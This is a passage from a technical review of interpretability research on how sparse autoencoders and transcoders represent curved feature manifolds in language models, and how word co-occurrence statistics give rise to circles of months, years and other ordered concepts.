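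The share of latents that capture a new feature then falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. If β is larger than α, the sum keeps growing, D rises in proportion to N, and tiling uses up only a constant fraction of the dictionary.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is about 1.36 and D grows as N^0.73, so increasing the dictionary size a hundredfold yields only about 29 times as many features. With these values, the sum above gives about 10,500 features for a million latents and 305,000 for a hundred million. In both cases, the most common feature takes up roughly 30 per cent of the latents.

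A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a separate simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold with gradual returns, while each of the others needed one latent. They kept α at 0.5 and made β much smaller. A simulated dictionary of 100 million latents represented 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold. The simulation solves the allocation problem numerically, without training an autoencoder, and training might not find that solution.

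### Signs of this in real dictionaries

Nobody knows α or β for a language model. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α from two Gemma Scope dictionaries, where the firing rate of latents falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and they read these as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because the slope in their own formula is −(1+α), which would make α negative and put both dictionaries in the harmless regime. Neither reading is strong evidence, because tiling and absorption change how often latents fire. Their other estimate, 0.07 or 0.34 depending on the study, uses the rate at which language models improve with size. It relies on the speculative assumption that features are the units a model acquires as it grows.

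To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β near 0.05, which would be in the harmful regime for any of the positive estimates of α. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The weekday circles in GPT-2 also vary in radius, and Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds do little harm in practice.

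The encoder may explain the difference. With a threshold, a latent can fire because a point lies in its direction or because the point is far from the centre. A latent that fires only within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1 would fire within 63 degrees at radius 2, so it would no longer be limited to a narrow arc. If this is right, the reassurance applies only to designs with thresholds, like those Michaud and colleagues tested. An encoder that keeps the k largest readings could still tile a shape whose radius varies, because it depends on the ranking of the readings and, without offsets, doubling a vector's length doesn't change that ranking.

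Comparing decoder directions is a more direct check, because thousands of latents crowded onto a circle would be nearly parallel to their neighbours. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a very close neighbour. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had one with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the dictionary that Michaud and colleagues examined, those neighbours never fired across more than 250 million tokens. Many of their live partners fired on single digits or letters. This rules out large numbers of latents crowding onto a simple curve, but not onto a shape of many dimensions, where even a fine tiling can leave wide angles between neighbours.

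Under the theory of atoms that Peng and colleagues defend, widening a dictionary should have the opposite effect. In their embedding-model dictionaries, latents for related word beginnings moved towards right angles as the dictionary widened, whereas latents that tile a curve should move closer together. Word beginnings form a hierarchy rather than a curve, so both accounts could be right about different features. A fairer test would measure the angles between latents for temperatures or years at several dictionary widths.

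### Capture, shattering and dilution

The allocation model gives the number of latents used for a shape, but not how the shape is divided among them. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Michaud and colleagues did their work, distinguishes three ways this can happen.

In capture, a small fixed group of latents represents the whole manifold. Their directions span the subspace that contains it, and their values act as coordinates. The size of the group is at most the dimension of that subspace, which can exceed the dimension of the manifold. For example, a circle has one dimension but needs two coordinates. In shattering, each region has its own latent, and moving along the manifold switches one latent off and the next one on. Dilution is intermediate: several latents fire at each point, the set changes gradually from point to point, and the whole manifold uses many more latents than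 in capture.

The team proved that capture occurs if the dictionary contains directions that span a k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction is accurate, and any two of the dictionary's directions overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a torus in four dimensions. The theorem assumes a suitable dictionary and replaces the one-step encoder with a slower search for the best code. Dalili and Mahdavi's result makes it doubtful that training produces such a dictionary, at least under a sparsity penalty.

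To see all three arrangements, the Goodfire team built artificial activations from 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each manifold occupied a randomly chosen subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and each test vector was a sum of points from four manifolds. The autoencoders had 512 latents and a fixed k between 3 and 25. A low k led to shattering and a high k to dilution. Capture worked best at an intermediate k, and groups of latents belonging to one manifold were clearest at a k of roughly 8 to 16.

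That range makes sense because the eight shapes need between one and four coordinates each, about 2.6 on average, so four shapes at once need about ten. With fewer latents, the autoencoder cannot represent all the coordinates, and with many more it can use redundant latents. A researcher with a real model doesn't know how many manifolds a typical activation vector contains, so they can't use this calculation to choose k.

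The team then studied the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of autoencoder: the original penalty-based design, one with a learned threshold for each latent, the fixed-k design, a variant that fixes only the average k, and one that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and the team analysed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For test manifolds, they collected activations on prompts that varied one quantity, such as the temperature in "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Other sets of prompts varied colour, age, day, year, place, sentence length, formality or political bias.

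For each manifold, the researchers picked latents one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most of what remained, and measured how well the chosen latents rebuilt the shape. On average across the manifolds and designs, reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the dimension of the subspace, then levelled off. Some excess was inevitable, because covering both sides of an axis can take two latents, but the researchers also found the overlapping, partly redundant latents that mark dilution. On the temperature manifold, a latent labelled as about cold weather fired at one end and another about extreme heat fired at the other.

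The years are harder to interpret. Most autoencoders had latents that fired on a particular last digit, and so every ten years, and others that represented the decade. The team takes this as another example of a manifold split into pieces. It could equally be a sensible two-part description, since a year is written as a decade and a digit, and someone who wanted to know how the model processes "1987" might prefer those latents to the curve. Varying a single quantity in the prompts guarantees a tidy set of points even if the model doesn't treat that quantity as a single thing.

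Other models show a similar division. In the Mistral 7B autoencoder that Engels and colleagues used to find circles, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28 per cent of the activation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line on a curved manifold, and families of sparse features divide this manifold into ranges. The paper compares these features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in one location.

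*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* shows that this picture does not always hold. It tested bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, and found curves with place-cell tiling when the model could work out the quantity from the identity of the token. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

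### Grouping latents by when they fire

When an autoencoder splits a manifold among many latents, researchers have to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues clustered latents by decoder direction, but this can separate latents that belong to the same manifold. Latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and latents that together capture a plane may be perpendicular. Another method is to group latents that fire together, but two latents may do so only because each tends to fire with a third.

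The Goodfire team separated direct from indirect association with the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Each latent i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if it fires and −1 if not. The probability of a whole pattern of states is proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ reflects how readily latent i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if i and j favour the same state and negative if they exclude each other, given the states of all the other latents. A coupling of zero means that the two are independent once the others are known.

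An example with three latents, A, B and C, shows how coupling differs from correlation. Suppose A and C have a coupling of 1, as do C and B, and everything else is set to zero. The correlation between A and C is then 0.76, and the correlation between A and B is 0.58, although A and B are not directly coupled. The Ising model joins only the two coupled pairs, whereas a method based on correlations would probably also join A and B.

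The team fitted the couplings to recorded firing patterns and used a standard algorithm to divide the latents into groups with strong couplings, whether positive or negative. The sign of the couplings then indicates the arrangement. Latents that capture a manifold fire together, so their couplings are positive. Shattering gives negative couplings, because when one latent fires, its neighbours do not. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings.

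To compare measures, they took three latents from each of three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and checked whether each measure sorted the nine latents into the right groups. Cosine similarity between decoder directions and correlation between activation values both failed. Ising couplings separated the groups cleanly, as did conditional co-activation, which is how often one latent fires when another does. With only nine latents, the test gives a good reason to look at firing as well as angles, but no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler count. The result is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that latents which fire together tend to have similar directions, because a tendency across thousands of latents can be too weak to sort nine of them.

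The procedure recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from a dictionary of about 33,000 latents, without using a list of known manifolds. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, for degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text.

The team acknowledges that latents responding to several things blur the pattern of joint firing, and that the groups can be no better than the tiling beneath them. In its analysis, capture and shattering produce well-defined groups, but dilution does not because its couplings are mixed. Dilution therefore requires an extra check that the group's activations have few dimensions. The team found dilution in Llama, so the method is least dependable in the case where it is most needed. The team describes grouping after training as a workaround, and Goodfire says it is developing new architectures to find manifolds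 directly. Dalili and Mahdavi instead build groups of latents into the autoencoder from the start.

### A geometric reading of instability and weak steering

Tiling may explain some of the disappointments with sparse autoencoders. If 24 latents cover a circle, they would cover it just as well if all of them were rotated by the same small angle. Two training runs could therefore divide the same circle at different places and share hardly any latents, even though both dictionaries describe it correctly.

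The Goodfire team tested this by comparing autoencoders of different designs. Their decoder directions matched weakly, and their activations on random text matched only slightly better. On the points of one manifold, however, the activations agreed strongly. The team concludes that the shapes are consistent across autoencoders but the individual latents are not. This fits the finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents span much the same subspace in every run. The agreement on a manifold is unsurprising, though, because the inputs all differ in one main respect, which any autoencoder that reconstructs them well has to encode. Tiling also can't fully explain instability, because the unstable latents in that earlier study were mostly rare and related to spelling, which is not an obvious candidate for a curve.

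Curvature may also explain why steering with single latents often has weak or erratic effects. If a latent covers one stretch of a curve, its direction is accurate only near that stretch. Pushing further in that direction moves the activation off the curve, into a region where the model's activations rarely fall.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measured how a model's answers change when its activations leave the curve. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. For each pair of days, they moved the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's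 answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, and sometimes a token that was not a day became more probable than any day near the midpoint. The results were similar for months, letters and ages.

Both routes end at the same place, so the experiment matters most for partial pushes, which steering with a chosen multiple usually involves. It is also better evidence about the end of the computation than about the layers where most steering happens, because layer 28 is close to the output, where distances between activations could be expected to follow distances between predictions. At layer 2, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues found abrupt steps when they moved a weekday round its circle. The straight paths also ran between averages rather than along the direction of any latent, so the link to weak steering with sparse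 autoencoders is still an inference.

A simpler explanation involves no curves. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each latent two scores based on the tokens its direction most directly promotes. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the latent is turned up. In the Gemma 2 models, latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Researchers who choose latents by the text that activates them, as is natural with a catalogue, will often pick ones that detect a concept without producing it.

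The two explanations are compatible, and another result supports steering with several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Latents whose directions resemble that of a linear probe for the behaviour tend to work about equally well, and adding these neighbours could improve the selection. We would expect this if a concept is divided among several latents, but ordinary feature splitting would produce the same result even if the representation were not curved.

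## How word co-occurrence explains some of the geometry

The best-developed explanation of why a model's activations place Monday next to Tuesday starts from the training text. Words that often appear near each other get similar vectors, and if their co-occurrence follows a calendar or a map, the vectors do too. A sparse autoencoder can split the resulting circle of weekdays into separate features, but it does not create the arrangement. The co-occurrence explanation corrects an older account, in which feature directions spread out to limit interference with one another.

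### Polytopes from unrelated features

The older account comes from a very small network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained on artificial data. The input x is a list of n feature strengths, most of them zero. A matrix W with one column wᵢ per feature compresses the list to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and its transpose expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

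Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. If only one feature is present at a time, the loss has two parts: one that falls as more features get their own direction, and one that grows with every positive overlap wᵢ · wⱼ. Negative overlaps add nothing to the loss because ReLU sets them to zero. For equally important features with directions of length 1, minimising the loss resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere.

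With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how rare the features were. When all of them were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. A larger network, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, sorted its features into small regular shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Elhage and colleagues identified the shapes from the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

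Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. For three directions 120 degrees apart, the share is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. It is 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 1/2 for an opposite pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. The measured shares clustered at fractions like these.

Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern they found might be "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to their toy network. Shi and colleagues point out that a quadratic training objective favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU network forms small polytopes.

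Language models arrange features differently. The Claude latents for related topics lie close together instead of spreading out, and the months form a circle in calendar order. In a polytope of unrelated features, any two corners could swap places without changing the loss, so training would not favour placing March between February and April. Elhage and colleagues also tested related features. Two features that always occurred together took perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring directions otherwise. When space was scarcer still, they merged into one. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions. These results begin to explain clusters, but correlations within separate pairs can't explain the order of the months, which requires correlations across a whole group of features.

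### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, gave the same kind of network real text. They start by splitting the reconstruction of a single feature into its parts:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

The sum runs over all the other features j. If feature j tends to be present when feature i is, the sum carries information about i. In the older picture, by contrast, the sum is noise, which the network limits by keeping overlaps small and filters out with a negative offset bᵢ.

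Suppose two words always appear together and the network has one dimension for both. If it gives each word a direction of length 0.71 pointing the same way, then ‖wᵢ‖² and the overlap are both 0.5. When the words appear, each gets 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from its partner, which adds up to the correct value of 1. With opposite directions of length 1, the two contributions would cancel and both reconstructions would be 0. However, if one word did appear alone, the network with the shared direction would reconstruct both words at 0.5, when the correct values are 1 and 0.

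The shared solution also needs smaller weights. Filtering requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared weights sum to roughly the number of features. If the data vary in only m independent ways, a linear network can reconstruct them with squared weights that sum to m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, therefore favours placing related features together.

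Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each of the 1.6 million training examples covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded only which of these words occurred in them. Because the features are the words themselves, the researchers knew the true list of features.

The directions for the months lay on a circle in calendar order, and principal component analysis of the months in the raw data gave the same arrangement. The directions for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months those words appear with. A separate linear decoder, one without a ReLU, recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, although no two of their directions were at right angles. This is only indirect evidence that the interference between directions helps, because a linear decoder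 would also succeed if the overlaps were small.

The word "Beatles" gives more direct evidence. The network recovered almost nothing when its input was only "Beatles" or only a band member's surname, but in real passages the R² for these words was above 0.5. In 81 per cent of test passages containing "Beatles", interference from the other words improved its reconstruction. When a passage contained the related words but not "Beatles", the negative offset and the ReLU filtered out the false signal.

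Most words still relied on filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but 4,073 others needed the ReLU. The balance depends on the number of dimensions. In a simpler test with 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle with fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs with six to ten, and at right angles with twelve. The same network can therefore produce both Elhage and colleagues' shapes and the ordered circle at different sizes. In the text experiment, the months lost their circular structure at a size where the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still had theirs.

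Groups of words with related meanings were distinct on a UMAP plot at 200 dimensions, less distinct at 800, and distinct again at 800 with weight decay. Even words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, lay among words with related meanings. A direction whose neighbours have related meanings may therefore belong to a concept that the model can barely detect.

Word co-occurrence could explain the lobes that Li and colleagues describe, in which latents that fired in the same blocks of text had similar directions. Peng and colleagues instead attribute clusters to a dictionary that is too small and so blends atoms together. If the model itself places related features close together, a wider dictionary should leave the clusters as tight as before.

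### Overlap and joint firing in real dictionaries

The text network has no sparse autoencoder in it. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, brought the idea to trained dictionaries by measuring how much two latents' overlap matters in practice:

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the unit-length decoder directions of latents i and j, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both latents fire, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their values when both fire. If Mᵢⱼ is equal, two latents with an overlap of 0.5 that fire together on 1 per cent of inputs get the same score as two with an overlap of 0.05 that fire together on 10 per cent.

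In autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, the most constrained designs reduced the overlap specifically between latents that fire together. Positive scores could remain in designs with offsets or an encoder separate from the decoder. This result shows that decoder angles depend partly on the autoencoder's design. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive score constructive, meaning only that the two latents' contributions reinforce each other in the reconstruction. That may or may not lower the error, so their result doesn't establish that language models benefit from overlap as the text network did.

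### Presence and value

Some circles do not come from co-occurrence. A network that learns to add numbers modulo 113 places the numbers on circles even if every pair appears equally often. To account for such cases, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature represents a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, and a weighted sum of the activations gives its value.

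Researchers trained a network on pairs of cities from the 1,000 largest in the United States to predict which of eight compass directions one lay in from the other. No pair appeared twice, so there were no correlations between cities to learn. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates and replaced the rest, more than 90 per cent of the dimensions, with their average. The network's accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 per cent. When they removed the coordinate directions instead, it fell to 22 per cent. For the network that adds modulo 113, accuracy was 94 per cent with only the corresponding directions kept and 3 per cent with them removed.

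Prieto and colleagues propose to distinguish the two cases by checking whether a shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence in the data. That works when the data have no correlations, as in the city task. It is less conclusive for the weekdays in a language model, which co-occur in a cycle and are also used in arithmetic. A model could learn the circle from the text and then use it for arithmetic. GPT-2 is consistent with this, since Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months in it although it could hardly do the sums. Gupta and colleagues found that the weekdays are seven separate states, which also fits presence codes better than a continuous value.

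The distinction matters to the debate over what "linear" means. If each month has its own direction and compression bends the twelve directions into a circle, the circle is compatible even with the strict view that every feature is a single direction. Value codes fit less well with Olah's looser view, in which a longer vector means a stronger feature, because doubling a cosine from 0.5 to 1 changes the angle from 60 degrees to zero but doesn't make the angle more strongly present.

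### From counts to sines and cosines

The text experiment reproduces the circle of months but does not show which correlations produce a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive an answer for word embeddings, where each word has a fixed vector.

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be how often words i and j appear within 16 words of each other, with closer pairs counting for more. The relevant similarity between the two words is

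Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is zero if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 0.67 if they appear together twice as often as that. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that word2vec, a standard method for learning embeddings, in effect finds vectors whose inner products match M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. These vectors are built from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector v is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by M, so that Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. Each of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues provides one coordinate, and the value of that coordinate for word i is √λ · vᵢ.

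Karkada and colleagues then assume that for words naming points on a calendar, a timeline or a map, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the two points. For example, it is the same for January and March as for July and September. They call this translation symmetry because moving both points by the same amount doesn't change Mᵢⱼ.

For n words evenly spaced round a cycle, write C(s) for the similarity of words s steps apart, and try a wave, vⱼ = cos(2πkj/n), as an eigenvector. Multiplying it by M gives, for word i,

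(Mv)ᵢ = Σₛ C(s) cos(2πk(i + s)/n) = cos(2πki/n) · Σₛ C(s) cos(2πks/n)

Expanding the cosine also produces a sine term, but it adds up to zero because C is the same in both directions. The wave has therefore come back unchanged except for the factor

λₖ = Σₛ C(s) cos(2πks/n)

so it is an eigenvector. The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue. Together they give each word a cosine and a sine as its coordinates, which is a position on a circle.

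The four seasons are a small enough case to work by hand. Suppose a season has similarity 1 to itself, 0.2 to each neighbour and −0.4 to the opposite season:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Autumn | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Winter | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

For k = 1, the cosines are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so λ₁ = 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The two eigenvectors are proportional to (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Scaling them to length 1 and multiplying by √1.4 gives the coordinates (0.84, 0) for spring, (0, 0.84) for summer, (−0.84, 0) for autumn and (0, −0.84) for winter, so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

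Of the two remaining eigenvectors, the constant one, with eigenvalue 1, gives every season the same coordinate, 0.5, so subtracting the average removes it. The alternating one, with eigenvalue 0.2, gives spring and autumn 0.22 and summer and winter −0.22, which bends the circle slightly out of its plane. Inner products over all four coordinates reproduce the table. For example, the inner product for spring and summer is 0 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2.

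The order comes entirely from the difference in similarity between neighbouring and opposite seasons. If every pair of seasons had similarity 0.2, three eigenvalues would equal 0.8 and the seasons would form a regular tetrahedron, with each as far from the others as possible. Elhage and colleagues also describe this shape.

In Wikipedia text, the similarity between two months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. The eigenvalues therefore shrink as the wave frequency k grows, so the slowest wave accounts for the most variance. This explains why the months form a circle when plotted on the first two principal components, and a saddle shape when a third is added.

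A sequence of years has a beginning and an end, so its waves don't join into a loop, and the theory predicts an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found such curves in embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, with kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles on those years breaks the symmetry. The waves also explain why a linear probe can read off a year or a latitude. A sum of a few waves approximates a straight scale, and each extra wave makes the reading more precise.

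The shapes in Gemma 2 2B were close to the predicted ones for months and years, and the broadest patterns across 48 US states also matched the predictions. The predictions used a rate of decay fitted to the Wikipedia counts. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. Gemma's tokenizer also splits years into digits, which makes the representations of 1735 and 1835 similar for reasons unrelated to time.

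### Deleting the months from one another's company

The derivation suggests that the circle depends on how often months appear with other months. Karkada and colleagues tested this by resetting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to what chance would give, which makes all the similarities between months zero. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the similarities that the researchers had deleted. (They left "May" out of the calculation of the plane because of its other meaning.)

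Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Suppose each seasonal word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

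Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) g(u + Δ) over the year. Translation symmetry is then a consequence of the shared season and no longer a separate assumption. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The 144 deleted entries are a fixed change, which matters less and less as that number grows.

The result depends on compression. The vectors have only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so they retain mainly the strongest co-occurrence patterns, one of which is the season. If they had enough dimensions to fit every entry, they could reproduce the zeros.

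In a smaller test, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again without any information on how months co-occur, and the months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. They had picked the seasonal words by comparing those words' embeddings with the months' embeddings, so the choice already relied on information about the calendar, a weakness the full-vocabulary test doesn't have.

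Both tests altered a table of counts. A stronger test would train a language model on a corpus from which every passage naming two or more months has been removed. If the account is right, the months should still form a circle in that model, but not if seasonal vocabulary is removed as well.

### Distances along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) study the same shapes by starting with the concept. They define a concept as a set of possible values with a distance between any two, such as hues on a colour wheel. They then ask what can be inferred about the distance between values from the distance between activations. Their main assumption is that for nearby values z and z′, a distance d apart, the cosine similarity of the representations is a smooth, decreasing function g of d².

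The representations have length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2g(d²). For small d this is about −2g′(0) d², where g′(0), the slope of g at zero, is negative. A short step of length d in the concept therefore becomes a step of length about √(−2g′(0)) · d in the model. A path along the curve is made up of many such steps, so its length is proportional to that of the path it represents, though straight-line distances across the space need not be proportional to distances in the concept.

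Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. For dates, length along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days. For colours, the match with the colour wheel was weaker. The years in GPT-2 were almost perfectly in order, but recent years lay further apart than earlier ones. The correlation reached 0.99 when the researchers measured each year by log(2019 − year), counting back from the model's release. On that scale, the gap from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times the gap from 1900 to 1909.

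This would not happen if years were equally spaced, as Karkada and colleagues assume. The two results may still be compatible if writers distinguish recent years more finely than distant ones, because co-occurrence in GPT-2's web training text could then depend on the difference between two years on a logarithmic scale. Counting years in similar text would test this. The logarithmic scale should also be tested on another model, because Modell and colleagues adopted it only after a linear one had failed.

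The two theories also differ for small gaps between words. If similarity falls exponentially with distance, as it does in Wikipedia, words four steps apart are only about twice as far apart in the full embedding as words one step apart. Under Modell and colleagues' assumption, they would be four times as far apart. The exponential decline gives the curve fine ripples at every scale, and dropping the fast waves smooths them out. That may be why distances in the text embeddings matched the concepts only after the researchers reduced the vectors to a few principal components.

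They also disagree about why the curves bend through extra dimensions. Modell and colleagues suggest that the bending is useful because it lets later layers compute more functions of a value with weighted sums. Karkada and colleagues explain the bends as higher-frequency waves that result from word co-occurrence statistics, whether or not they are useful to the model.

### What word statistics leave unexplained

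The proofs concern word embeddings, and a language model could develop a similar shape for other reasons. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well fixed word vectors predict the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. For nearly 40,000 places, a linear probe on the averaged vectors of the words in each name predicted the coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 in published results for Llama 2. For year of death, word vectors reached 0.42 to 0.57.

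Much of the remaining gap between language models and word vectors comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles did as well as Pythia 2.8B on places and Llama 2 7B on years of death. The language models beat word vectors mostly at choosing the right country or century, and none of the methods ordered items well within a country or century. Barenholtz concludes that researchers cannot tell from a successful probe alone whether it reflects a map inside the model or word associations. The same caution applies to any smooth curve found by probing.

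Karkada and colleagues left hierarchies unexplained, but Nava and Wyart have since extended the method to them. They assume that two words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet's tree of concepts. In an invented example, two birds and two flowers have similarities of 0.5 within each kind and 0.1 between kinds. Apart from the constant pattern, the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, 1.3, is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates birds from flowers. The patterns that separate the two birds or the two flowers have an eigenvalue of 0.5. For regular trees, Nava and Wyart prove that the main directions always go from broad divisions to fine ones, and they found the same order in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Real hierarchies are less regular, so this explains them only partly.

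These theories have a larger gap in how they treat context. They use co-occurrence counts taken over whole passages, whereas an activation vector belongs to one token. "Monday" and "Tuesday" may appear in the same paragraph, but a single token cannot be both, and in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, mutually exclusive features tended to move apart. The theories also do not account for vectors that change as a text unfolds, as in belief-state geometry, where activations track a model's running estimate of what is generating the text.

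The fixed embedding of "May" lies off the circle of months because "may" is also a verb. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the word alone, its representation stayed off the circle in every layer. When the word followed "The month of the year is", its representation moved into place between April and June over successive layers. Co-occurrence explains the circle, but not how the layers used the preceding words to move "May" onto it.

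## How features act on one another within a forward pass

To find out how a model's layers position "May", researchers have to follow features through a forward pass, which is a single run through all the layers to predict the next token. A sparse autoencoder covers only one of those layers.

No single number describes how a latent at one layer affects a latent at a later layer, even with an autoencoder at both. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of neurons that processes each token separately. Because the neurons are nonlinear, the effect of the earlier latent depends on what else is active.

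A transcoder avoids this by replacing the neurons. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct activations, with transcoders, which imitate what an MLP does to its input. A transcoder reads the MLP's input and is trained to produce the MLP's output from a few active latents. When transcoders replace every MLP, only attention, rescaling steps and addition in the residual stream separate the latents of one layer from those of the next.

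### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each latent reads the residual stream at its own layer and contributes to the MLP output there and at every later layer. Let x⁽ˡ⁾ be the residual stream at layer l, a⁽ˡ⁾ the latents and ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ the imitation of the MLP's output. Then

a⁽ˡ⁾ = JumpReLU(E⁽ˡ⁾ x⁽ˡ⁾)

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = D⁽¹→ˡ⁾ a⁽¹⁾ + D⁽²→ˡ⁾ a⁽²⁾ + … + D⁽ˡ→ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁾

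JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The largest of these transcoders had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model, with an average of 88 active per token, and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235 active per token.

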